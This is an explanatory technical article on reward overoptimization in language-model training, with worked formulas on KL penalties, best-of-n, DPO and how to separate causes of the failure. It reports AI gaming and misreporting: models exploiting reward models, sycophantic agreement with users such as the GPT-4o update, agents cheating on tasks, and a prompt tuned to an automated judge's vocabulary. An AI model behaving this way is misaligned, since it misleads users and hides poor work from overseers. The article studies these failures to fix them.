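# Is Reward Overoptimization One Failure or Several? Separate Causes and Their Fixes

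## Optimizing a language model against an imperfect reward

Reward overoptimization is a failure that can occur when developers tune a language model to score higher on an automatic measure of answer quality. At first the answers improve along with the score, but then they get worse while the score keeps rising. This is an example of Goodhart's law, an idea from economics popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

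A person has to read and check an answer to know whether it is helpful and accurate, and tuning a language model takes far more judgments than people can supply. So developers collect a limited number of human judgments, train a second network to predict them, and optimize the model against the predictions. The predicted score is the proxy reward, and the quality developers want is the true reward, or gold reward. Experiments seldom measure the true reward directly, so researchers use a trusted stand-in, such as human ratings, a check for the correct answer, or a larger scoring network. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a network with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges because collecting enough human labels would have cost too much.

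### How a reward model learns from preferences

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a proxy reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual recipe. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The standard statistical model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the probability of a choice to the difference between two scores:

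P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred by annotators. A lead of 1 raises that chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 to about 88%. Training adjusts the network to fit these probabilities to the recorded choices as closely as possible. The network is often a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

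Pairwise choices carry information only about differences in score, so adding 5 to every score would leave the fit unchanged. The data also come from particular people judging particular responses. If those annotators preferred answers that flattered them, the reward model will give flattering answers higher scores. Its scores are extrapolations when the text is unlike anything the annotators judged.

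### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n

Developers use a reward model in two main ways. The first changes the language model itself. Reinforcement learning has the model generate responses, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score well. The rule that assigns probabilities to responses is a policy, and the model before optimization is the reference policy. Left unchecked, the optimized policy can drift far from the reference policy and into text that merely exploits the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) is an early case: labelers chose the best of four responses, a reward model learned from their choices, and a penalty held the policy near its starting point. The objective is to maximize

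average proxy reward − τ × KL(optimized policy ‖ reference policy)

where τ sets the weight of the penalty and λ = 1/τ is the optimization strength. The exact solution is simple to state. It multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(λ × proxy reward) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Practical training algorithms only approximate it.

KL divergence, the quantity in the penalty, measures how far the new policy has moved. Take a response drawn from the new policy, divide its new probability by its old one, and take the natural logarithm; the KL divergence is the average of that number, in units called nats. Suppose the reference policy has only two possible answers to a mistaken user, a correction and an agreement, and gives each half the time. If the optimized policy agrees 90% of the time, the divergence is

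0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

Making a rare behavior common requires much more KL divergence from the reference policy than shifting weight among behaviors that are already common. If the reference policy agrees half the time, a policy that always agrees has diverged from it by log 2, or 0.69 nats. Always giving an answer that the reference policy gives once in a thousand tries requires a divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

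Best-of-n involves no training at all. It draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) the procedure appears as a mildly optimized policy, a simple alternative to reinforcement learning. It can hold its own: according to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, best-of-64 beat the reinforcement-learned version of WebGPT, a question-answering model that browses the web. The usual formula for the distance best-of-n travels is

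KL = log n − (n−1)/n

For n = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats, and for n = 1,000 it gives 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.91 nats. Because the value grows only logarithmically with n, reaching 10 nats takes roughly 60,000 draws per prompt.

The formula for best-of-n's KL divergence is in general only an upper bound, though many papers treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024). Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the lower-scoring output only when all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The true divergence therefore never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula becomes accurate when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same response twice, which can be true of long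 free-form answers but not of one-word answers. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect, and they advise against using KL to compare the two methods.

### Overoptimization, reward hacking and harmless error

Reward overoptimization occurs when further optimization raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized model has really improved at the task the proxy measures, but that task is the wrong one.

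Reward hacking, the wider term, means gaining proxy reward by exploiting the proxy's errors, whether or not the true reward falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case in which it did not fall. A revised prompt that adopted an automated judge's favored vocabulary raised the judge's approval rate for a system's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. The term also covers agents that cheat on assigned work. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) discusses reward hacking in this sense, covering a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models cheat far less on complex tasks.

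Formal definitions of reward hacking differ. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They called a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and showed that hardly any proxy meets this condition when all randomized policies are allowed. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behavior, and counts it as hacked if optimizing it leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy's. Suppose a run starts at the reference policy's true reward of 0, rises to 0.5 and then falls to 0.3. It has overoptimized, but it doesn't count as reward hacking under this second definition because its true reward is still above 0.

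A proxy can also be badly wrong without doing damage. Wahi gives the simplest case, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. If three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the proxy gives them 6, 7 and 8, best-of-n picks the same response either way. The constant can differ between prompts, because best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt. The constant doesn't change the ideal solution of the KL-penalized objective either, because it multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized.

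So the harm comes from how a proxy's error varies from one response to another, not from the error's average size.

### Three candidate failures

Suppose a user wrongly claims that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon, and asks how wide it must be. The reference policy corrects the mistake about half the time, agrees and invents a width about half the time, and in one of every thousand responses produces strange text, such as a run of repeated rare tokens (the word fragments from which models build text).

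Correcting, agreeing and emitting strange text are three modes. A mode here is a recognizable kind of answer or strategy, not the single most likely output, as in statistics. The idea has a formal counterpart in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), which sorts responses to users with false beliefs by whether they endorse the belief, then tracks the probability of endorsement as optimization strengthens, for both KL-penalized training and best-of-n.

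Within-mode exploitation occurs when optimization favors answers that the proxy overrates relative to others of the same mode. For example, a reward model may score corrections too high when they sound more authoritative or cite a source that does not exist. The optimized model then still returns corrections, but more of them have these features.

The error can also vary between modes. If annotators tended to prefer agreement, the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average, and optimization moves probability from correcting to agreeing. This is wrong mode selection, and it takes little optimization. If every agreeing answer outscored every correction, best-of-4 would already agree about 94% of the time. Something similar seems to have happened with OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o. An April 2025 update made it noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three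 days later, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the changes weakened the main reward signal. This explanation fits wrong mode selection, but one company's account of one update cannot rule out other causes.

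Finally, the reward model can be wrong about text unlike anything in its training data, which is called out-of-distribution reward error. In the example, the reward model makes this error on the strange text. Lambert lists repeated rare tokens among the known exploits of reward models, and Laidlaw and colleagues note that optimizing a learned reward eventually produces nonsensical responses. Even if the strange text outscores everything else, best-of-16 will rarely return it, because it has about a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16 draws. With 1,000 draws, the chance rises to 63%.

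The distances computed earlier show why it helps to look at changes within modes as well as between them. Best-of-16 on long answers produces a distance of about 1.8 nats, of which going from an even split to near-certain agreement accounts for about 0.7. The remaining 1.1 nats or more must come from selection among answers of the same kind, even in a case that looks like a simple shift toward flattery.

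### When two failures count as separate

The division into three is an analytic scheme, not an established standard, and there is a respectable case for a single phenomenon. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define one quantity, the gap between true and proxy reward, and treat verbosity, sycophancy and tampering with the evaluator as different strategies for exploiting it. They argue that the gap opens because a score compresses complex human aims into a single number, and that strong optimization then carries the policy into regions where the proxy breaks down. Some gap always exists, almost by definition, but their claim about where the damage happens is substantive. Wahi disputes it, arguing that a proxy can already be badly wrong close to the reference policy, so optimization can do harm without moving the policy far from it.

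*AI Finds A Way* (2026) classifies failures by remedy, separating flawed reward signals, which need a new reward, from loopholes in the training environment, which need repairs to the environment. It acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists four mechanisms, including exploiting a learned reward, and warns against combining them into a single rate. All three candidate failures here involve exploiting a learned reward, so neither classification settles whether they are distinct.

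A test can. Two candidates count as separate failures if they have different causes, show different measurable signs, and respond differently to the same intervention. The scheme makes these predictions:

| Candidate | Cause | Measurable sign | Intervention that should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-mode exploitation | Errors that vary from answer to answer within a familiar kind | The mix of modes holds steady while the proxy reward of chosen answers outruns their true reward | Averaging reward models whose errors are independent |
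| Wrong mode selection | An error shared by a whole kind of answer, often inherited from annotators | The worse mode's share grows with n or λ | Correcting the preference data, or penalizing that mode |
| Out-of-distribution reward error | No comparable text in the reward model's training data | Chosen outputs look unfamiliar, and separately trained reward models disagree about them | Limiting movement, or lowering the score where the proxy may be wrong (pessimism) |

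The last column matters most, because distinguishing between failures that have the same fix would be of little practical use. For instance, averaging several reward models trained on the same comparisons should leave the agreement problem largely unchanged, because they all learn to reward agreement from the same data.

The scheme has two weaknesses. First, the classification depends on how researchers choose the modes. Treating "correction with an invented source" as a separate mode turns a within-mode failure into a wrong-mode failure without changing any outputs, so researchers have to define the modes before they look at the results. Second, strange text is also a kind of answer, so a shift toward it is also a shift between modes. It has a different cause from a shift toward agreeing answers, because the reward model's annotators saw plenty of agreeing answers and liked them but never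 saw the strange text.

### The earlier classification

The best-known attempt to split Goodhart's law into parts is older than most of this work. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four variants:

- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it.
- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
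- Causal: the optimizer's own intervention breaks the relation, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the choice of proxy.

Regressional Goodhart resembles within-mode exploitation, and extremal Goodhart resembles out-of-distribution reward error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between these two variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Wrong mode selection has no clear counterpart. It is probably closest to causal Goodhart, since an annotator's preference for agreement is neither noise nor a feature of extreme cases. Gao and colleagues illustrate causal Goodhart with a reward model that gives long answers higher scores because informative answers happen to be long. Adversarial Goodhart matches none of the three candidates. Manheim (2018) later covered it separately in *Multiparty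 Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, which is about systems with several agents, and Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak to attempt it.

Manheim and Garrabrant observed that the variants often occur together, so a single measured decline in true reward may come from several of them at once. Gao and colleagues nonetheless attributed different parts of their fitted curves to different variants, and expected the extremal variant to cause most of the decline.

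## What the overoptimization curves separate and what they leave mixed

Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against distance from the reference policy, fitted the curves with two-coefficient formulas, and linked each coefficient mainly to one kind of error. If that link holds, developers could tell from a curve's shape which kind of error they are dealing with.

### The experiment

The reference policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations of instruction following. The researchers created 100,000 synthetic comparisons by scoring pairs of its responses with their 6-billion-parameter gold reward model and labeling the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They held out 10% of the comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized against each proxy, by reinforcement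 learning or best-of-n, and recorded both proxy and gold reward along the way. They set the reference policy's average reward to 0 and measured gold reward in standard deviations.

This design almost completely hides wrong mode selection, one of the three candidate failures, because the gold model both supplied the labels and served as the true reward. If the gold model scored flattering answers too high, a policy that became more flattering would appear to improve. The curves therefore cannot show wrong mode selection that begins with the annotators. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their setting is that it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want.

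### Two formulas and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. The fitted formulas for true reward are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

A larger α makes true reward rise faster, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner. The coefficients depend on the proxy and the optimization method.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where true reward is α²/(4β). The curve is symmetrical about the peak, so the gain is gone at twice the peak distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero at d = e^(α/β − 1). True reward there is β times that distance, and the gain is gone at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance.

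With invented coefficients of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 draws per prompt.

| Draws (n) | KL in nats | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

In this example, sixteen draws already achieve 90% of the best possible gain. The same coefficients in the reinforcement learning formula would give a peak at d ≈ 20, or about 400 nats, so coefficients from one method cannot be used for the other.

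Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the result well. The table also shows why this check, the study's best known, was demanding, since most of the fall in the invented example happens between n = 1,000 and n = 60,000.

A formula can predict a curve well without describing what causes it, and Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by fitting different shapes to the data. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and they say it is probably wrong near the origin. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) removes the infinite slope but made predictions at larger distances substantially worse. They also tried power laws, which needed an extra coefficient and ended up close to the logarithm.

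Distance is also an imperfect measure of optimization, because a policy can change in ways that add KL divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of distance, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold.

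### Noise, unfamiliar text and the two coefficients

Gao and colleagues began their reading of the coefficients with the simplest kind of error, in which the proxy reward is the true reward X plus independent noise Z. If both are normally distributed, the expected true reward of a response with proxy reward c is

E[X | X + Z = c] = E[X] + (c − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Suppose the true reward and the noise both average 0 and have equal variance. A response with a proxy reward of 2 then has an expected true reward of 1, so half of the proxy gain is real. If the noise has three times the variance of the true reward, a quarter is real. More of this kind of noise shrinks the fraction and flattens the curve. But the fraction stays positive, so choosing a response with a higher proxy reward always raises the expected true reward, and the curve doesn't turn down.

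The proof covers normal noise exactly and small bounded noise approximately. It doesn't cover heavy-tailed errors, where huge mistakes are not especially rare. Those errors and the four shapes that a curve of true reward can take belong in the discussion of limits on optimization strength.

Since the measured curves did turn down, Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise broke these assumptions or another kind of error was present. Proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d, so they interpreted the amount by which α falls below the proxy's slope as the loss to noise. If proxy reward rose by 1.6 per unit of d and α were 0.8, noise would remove half the gain. They attributed β mostly to out-of-distribution failure.

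*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* has some evidence for treating the two coefficients differently. In its reinforcement learning runs, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while a single value of α fit all proxy sizes. This pattern is what one would want to see if the coefficients measure separate failures. The paper interprets the fall in β as a sign that larger reward models are more robust. With best-of-n, however, both coefficients changed with proxy size. Both methods used the same proxies and training data, so if α measures the loss from noise, it is hard to see why that loss should depend on proxy size under only one of them.

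"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses answer length to illustrate both causal and extremal Goodhart. In the causal example, the reward model favors long answers, and the paper predicts that the resulting loss will look like noise. In the extremal example, length may be a good sign of quality within the training data but stop being one for much longer answers, in which case the loss belongs to β. Both would produce long answers, so seeing them in the outputs would not show which kind of Goodhart caused the loss.

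In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that nothing guarantees that each term in the formulas measures a separate Goodhart effect. An author replied that at least the noise that meets the assumptions of the formula above does separate cleanly, but agreed that the rest is less clear. However, someone who has only the curve cannot check whether the noise meets those assumptions.

### Why one averaged curve cannot identify its causes

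A short calculation shows how much the early slope leaves out. Consider one prompt and the ideal solution of the KL-penalized objective. For a small optimization strength λ, expected true reward rises by about λ times the covariance of true and proxy reward, and the KL divergence is about λ²/2 times the variance of the proxy reward. Eliminating λ gives

gain in true reward ≈ √2 × ρ × σ × d

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among the reference policy's responses and ρ is the correlation between true and proxy reward. The error enters only through ρ. Independent noise with the same variance as the true reward gives ρ ≈ 0.71. Now take a proxy with no noise at all, which ranks corrections perfectly against each other and agreements perfectly against each other, but has the two modes the wrong way round. Suppose both modes are equally common, quality within each has a standard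 deviation of 1, corrections are really better by 0.83 on average, and the proxy scores them 0.83 lower. The correlation is again 0.71. Relative to how much the true rewards vary, the two curves start with the same slope, though one proxy is making random errors and the other is systematically favoring agreement.

The fall in average true reward is also hard to interpret, because different failures can produce the same drop. A drop of 0.3 could mean that every answer became 0.3 worse because it now cites an invented source, that one answer in ten changed from a correction to an agreement worth 3 less, or that three answers in a hundred turned into strange text worth 10 less. A developer would want to respond differently in each case.

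Averaging over prompts also hides how reward changes on individual prompts. Gao and colleagues printed the answers that best-of-n chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 it chose "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. At n = 100 it chose an answer about a tornado, with a gold reward of −0.34, and at n = 30,000 it chose an answer about a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55. The proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90 to 0.95. Gold reward on this question fell and then recovered, and the smooth hump appears only in the average over many questions. The gold model also has limits, since it scored the pothole above the sponge, the usual answer to the riddle.

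People who think overoptimization is a single phenomenon can accept all of this. Wang and colleagues explain reward hacking through one general mechanism, but they also describe overoptimization as the combined result of several kinds of exploitation. The curve shows a combined effect on either view, and the disagreement is about whether its parts need different fixes.

A stronger case for a single cause, however, is that one source of error can reproduce a good part of the curve. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised true reward and reduced overoptimization, but they found no clean law for the effect. Below about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not help, but using four times as many different comparisons did. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias,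 2026) derives the effect of a shortage of comparisons alone. Its model assumes that true rewards are independent normal draws and that limited information is the only problem. A budget of K nats is roughly enough to pick the best of e^K responses, and the expected maximum of N normal draws grows like √(2 log N), so the gain grows like √(2K). This accounts for the early rise in proportion to d. But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the data impose a ceiling on the gain that grows only like √(log M).

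They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the peak gain under best-of-n followed √(log M) with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M. Log M fit almost as well, at 0.990, and √(log M) was clearly better only for the larger proxies. The gain grows slowly with more data, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

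Too little data explains why gains run out, but not why true reward falls. To show that a policy can come close to the ceiling, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy that scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons. With such a proxy, expected true reward equals expected proxy reward, so more optimization can't lower it. A decline requires a reward model that scores some responses higher than its data justify. Their experiments do not show which responses those are.

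### Retraining the reward model

An intervention can reveal what a curve conceals, and the formulas yield a prediction about one. Developers often collect fresh comparisons on the current policy's responses, train a new reward model, and continue. Gao and colleagues asked what this should achieve if a total distance d is covered in k equal rounds. Each round covers d/k, and the reinforcement learning formula gives it a gain of

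(d/k) × (α − β log(d/k))

There are k rounds, and log(d/k) is log d − log k, so the total is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold reward. It reduces the loss from the β term, which the paper attributes mostly to out-of-distribution failure, but doesn't change the loss the paper attributes to noise. This is an early version of the claim that different failures need different fixes.

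The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that distances add up. The conclusion about noise follows almost directly from the first assumption, since a loss located in α can't change if α is held constant. For a fixed total distance d, the formula predicts diminishing returns. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. If developers also choose the best distance for each number of rounds k, the peak reward is k times as high as with one round. Gao and colleagues did not expect the result to hold beyond some maximum number of rounds.

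In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 410 million and proxies of 70 and 160 million. After one round, true reward collapsed beyond a distance of about 200 nats and fell below its starting level. When they retrained the proxy and restarted from the reference policy each round, true reward stayed positive even at large distances. The gains leveled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

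Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, though that may only reflect the larger amount of data. When Wolf and colleagues trained reward models on the latest round's comparisons alone, so that the amount of data did not grow, true reward still improved substantially over the first round. Collecting comparisons on the current policy's outputs therefore apparently helps. One would expect this if out-of-distribution error causes much of the decline, although fresh comparisons could also correct a mode that the earlier reward model had misjudged.

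The assumption that distances add up requires each round to continue from the last policy, and that setup failed. Policies that had overoptimized once did not recover, and their average true reward was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues partly attribute this to a loss of variety in the outputs after prolonged optimization. A better reward model can't reward good answers that the policy has stopped producing. They compared reward curves and reward distributions but did not track α and β separately, so the claim that retraining leaves the noise loss unchanged has still not been tested directly.

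### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they varied the penalty, true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the initial policy. A stronger penalty acted like early stopping, because the run settled at a shorter distance with the same true reward an unpenalized run had at that distance. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance with no measurable gain in true reward, so it widened the gap between the two.

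They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, which slows the drift from the reference policy even when the explicit penalty is zero. They could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

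If the result holds, an improvement from a stronger KL penalty is poor evidence of which failure was occurring. Stopping closer to the initial policy limits the damage from exploited noise, a shift toward agreement, or strange text, as long as each gets worse as the policy moves further away.

### Curves for direct preference optimization

Some widely used methods have no separate reward model to exploit, and their curves still turn down. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective and solves it for the reward:

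reward = τ × log(optimized probability / reference probability) + a constant for each prompt

The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. DPO can thus adjust the policy directly until these implicit rewards fit the annotators' recorded choices.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two relatives with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven penalty strengths each. As a stand-in for true reward, they used the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. With all three methods, this share rose and then fell. Under weak penalties, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model overoptimized almost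 at once, while the largest showed little decline under IPO.

The formula d(α − β log d) fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. Because the data could not distinguish the two formulas, a good fit to either is weak evidence that the same process is at work as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

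Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the cause may be different. Preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, and the DPO loss depends only on the responses in the data. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain only two judgments, from one annotator who preferred A to B and another who preferred B to A. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the new policy does too. The loss is therefore the same whether the new policy splits all the probability evenly between A and B or gives almost all of it to C, which no annotator saw. In a toy problem with a single recorded preference, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

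This resembles out-of-distribution reward error because the problem is with responses that nobody judged. But in ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy produces such responses during training and the reward model scores them too high, while in DPO nothing scores them. Lowering the reward model's score on unfamiliar text, a natural remedy in reinforcement learning, therefore has no direct equivalent in DPO.

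Unseen responses were probably not the only cause of the overoptimization. DPO also tends to exploit length, and when Rafailov and colleagues corrected for this, the curve changed but the overoptimization remained and may have worsened. Weaker models extrapolated from length more strongly than larger ones.

Keeping the policy close to the reference helps DPO. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), reweighting the training examples kept KL divergence much lower when the penalty was weak, and win rates under a gold reward model avoided the usual decline. Because the policy also stayed closer to the reference, this result is ambiguous in the same way as early stopping.

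The decline also occurs without a fixed dataset. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models with online DPO, in which the current policy keeps generating new pairs of responses and a fixed judge model chooses between them. They rated the policies with a larger gold judge on the Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into ratings. Between their peak and the end of training, policies trained with judges that answered directly lost 60 points on average, and those trained with judges that reasoned first lost 130. Noise explains some of this loss, since the highest of about 47 noisy ratings is almost certain to exceed the last. It is a less likely explanation for one policy's fall from 803 to 501.

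Weaker penalties gave higher gold ratings in these runs. Among the runs with recorded distances, lowering the penalty coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from 357 to 1,122. We would expect this if the more heavily penalized policies were still on the rising part of their curves. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than direct-answer judges did, yet produced policies with lower peaks in seven of eight matched comparisons. Errors on unfamiliar, policy-written stories would explain this, but Raychev and colleagues say that their results do not identify the mechanism. In one setting where direct-answer judges had produced the higher-rated policy, 94% of its stories at the peak began with the same line, a repetition that the ratings do not show.

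## Splitting the change in true reward into parts

Two proxies with very different errors can produce the same early slope, because that slope depends only on how true and proxy reward vary together. Sorting the responses into modes gives more information by splitting the slope into a part due to selection among answers of the same kind and a part due to shifts between kinds. The mathematics behind each step is standard, but the combination of steps and the numerical examples do not come from a published paper.

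### The slope as a covariance

For a single prompt, the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(λ × proxy reward) and divides by a constant, Z, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Expected true reward is therefore a fraction. Its numerator adds up reference probability × e^(λ × proxy) × true reward over all responses, and its denominator is Z. Differentiating e^(λ × proxy) with respect to λ multiplies it by the proxy reward. By the quotient rule, the slope is the average of true × proxy minus the average of true times the average of proxy, which is the definition of a covariance:

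d(expected true reward)/dλ = Cov(true, proxy)

The covariance is over responses from the policy at the current λ, so it changes as optimization proceeds. Shapira and colleagues prove this identity for any bounded measure of behavior, and here we use true reward as the measure.

Replacing true reward with proxy reward in the covariance gives the variance of the proxy, which is never negative, so the proxy reward keeps rising. Overoptimization begins when the covariance between true and proxy reward turns negative, a condition that *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) also derives. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) likewise places the peak of true reward where this covariance is zero, for a soft form of best-of-n that chooses among the n draws at random but favors higher scores.

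Writing the proxy as true reward plus an error gives

Cov(true, proxy) = Var(true) + Cov(true, error)

True reward can fall only if the proxy tends to overrate bad responses, and does so strongly enough to outweigh the variance of true reward. Independent noise contributes nothing to the second term. Expected true reward is the same with or without it at every λ, because e^(λ × (true + noise)) is a product and the noise factor cancels in the average. A formula in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) leads to the same conclusion. Gans splits the reward into true quality and a spurious feature, which distorts selection for quality only if it varies with quality.

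A noisier proxy reaches the same true reward at the same λ, but farther from the reference policy, because selecting for noise adds KL divergence without adding true reward. This is consistent with the finding of Gao and colleagues that noise flattens the curve, since they plotted true reward against distance.

### Within modes and between modes

Now give every response one mode label. The law of total covariance splits the slope exactly:

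Cov(true, proxy) = average covariance inside the modes + covariance between the modes' average rewards

Both terms weight each mode by its current share of the responses. The within-mode term is positive if better answers of a given kind also tend to score higher. The between-mode term is negative if the proxy favors the worse kinds. With two modes, the between-mode term is

q(1 − q) × (difference in average proxy) × (difference in average true reward)

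where q is the worse mode's share and both differences are worse mode minus better mode. The factor q(1 − q) is close to zero when the policy almost always gives the same kind of answer. Shapira and colleagues accordingly point out that a model confident in its own knowledge has little room to become more sycophantic.

The two proxies in the earlier calculation had the same correlation of 0.71 with true reward, but the split shows how they differ. If corrections and agreements are equally common and differ in true quality by 0.83, the between-mode term is +0.17 for the proxy with random noise and −0.17 for the proxy that ranks the two modes in the wrong order. The within-mode term is 1 for both.

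The calculation must be done separately for each prompt, because a policy can move probability between answers to the same prompt but not between prompts. If researchers pool responses to many prompts, easy prompts with high true and proxy rewards will raise the covariance, even though optimization cannot gain reward from differences between prompts. *The Generalized Law of Total Covariance* (2022) extends the law to several labels, so researchers can split the covariance by prompt and then by mode.

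### An example with two turning points

Suppose the worse mode starts with 10% of the responses. Its average proxy reward is 2 higher than the better mode's, and its average true reward is 2 lower. Inside each mode, proxy reward is normally distributed with variance 1, and true reward rises by an average of 0.5 for each extra unit of proxy reward. The covariance between the two rewards inside each mode is therefore 0.5.

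Multiplying a normal distribution with variance 1 by e^(λ × proxy) moves its mean up by λ and leaves its variance alone. Average proxy reward in each mode thus rises by λ and average true reward by 0.5λ. The odds of the worse mode, initially 1 to 9, grow by a factor of e^(2λ). Measured from the reference policy's average,

true reward = 0.5λ − 2(q − 0.1)

slope = 0.5 − 4q(1 − q)

The slope is zero when q(1 − q) = 0.125, which means q ≈ 14.6% or q ≈ 85.4%. The policy reaches these shares at λ ≈ 0.22 and λ ≈ 1.98.

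| λ | Worse mode's share | Within-mode term | Between-mode term | Slope of true reward | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.50 | −0.36 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.22 | 15% | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 0.50 | −0.71 | −0.21 | −0.01 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 45% | 0.50 | −0.99 | −0.49 | −0.20 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.50 | −0.49 | 0.01 | −0.52 | 3.52 |
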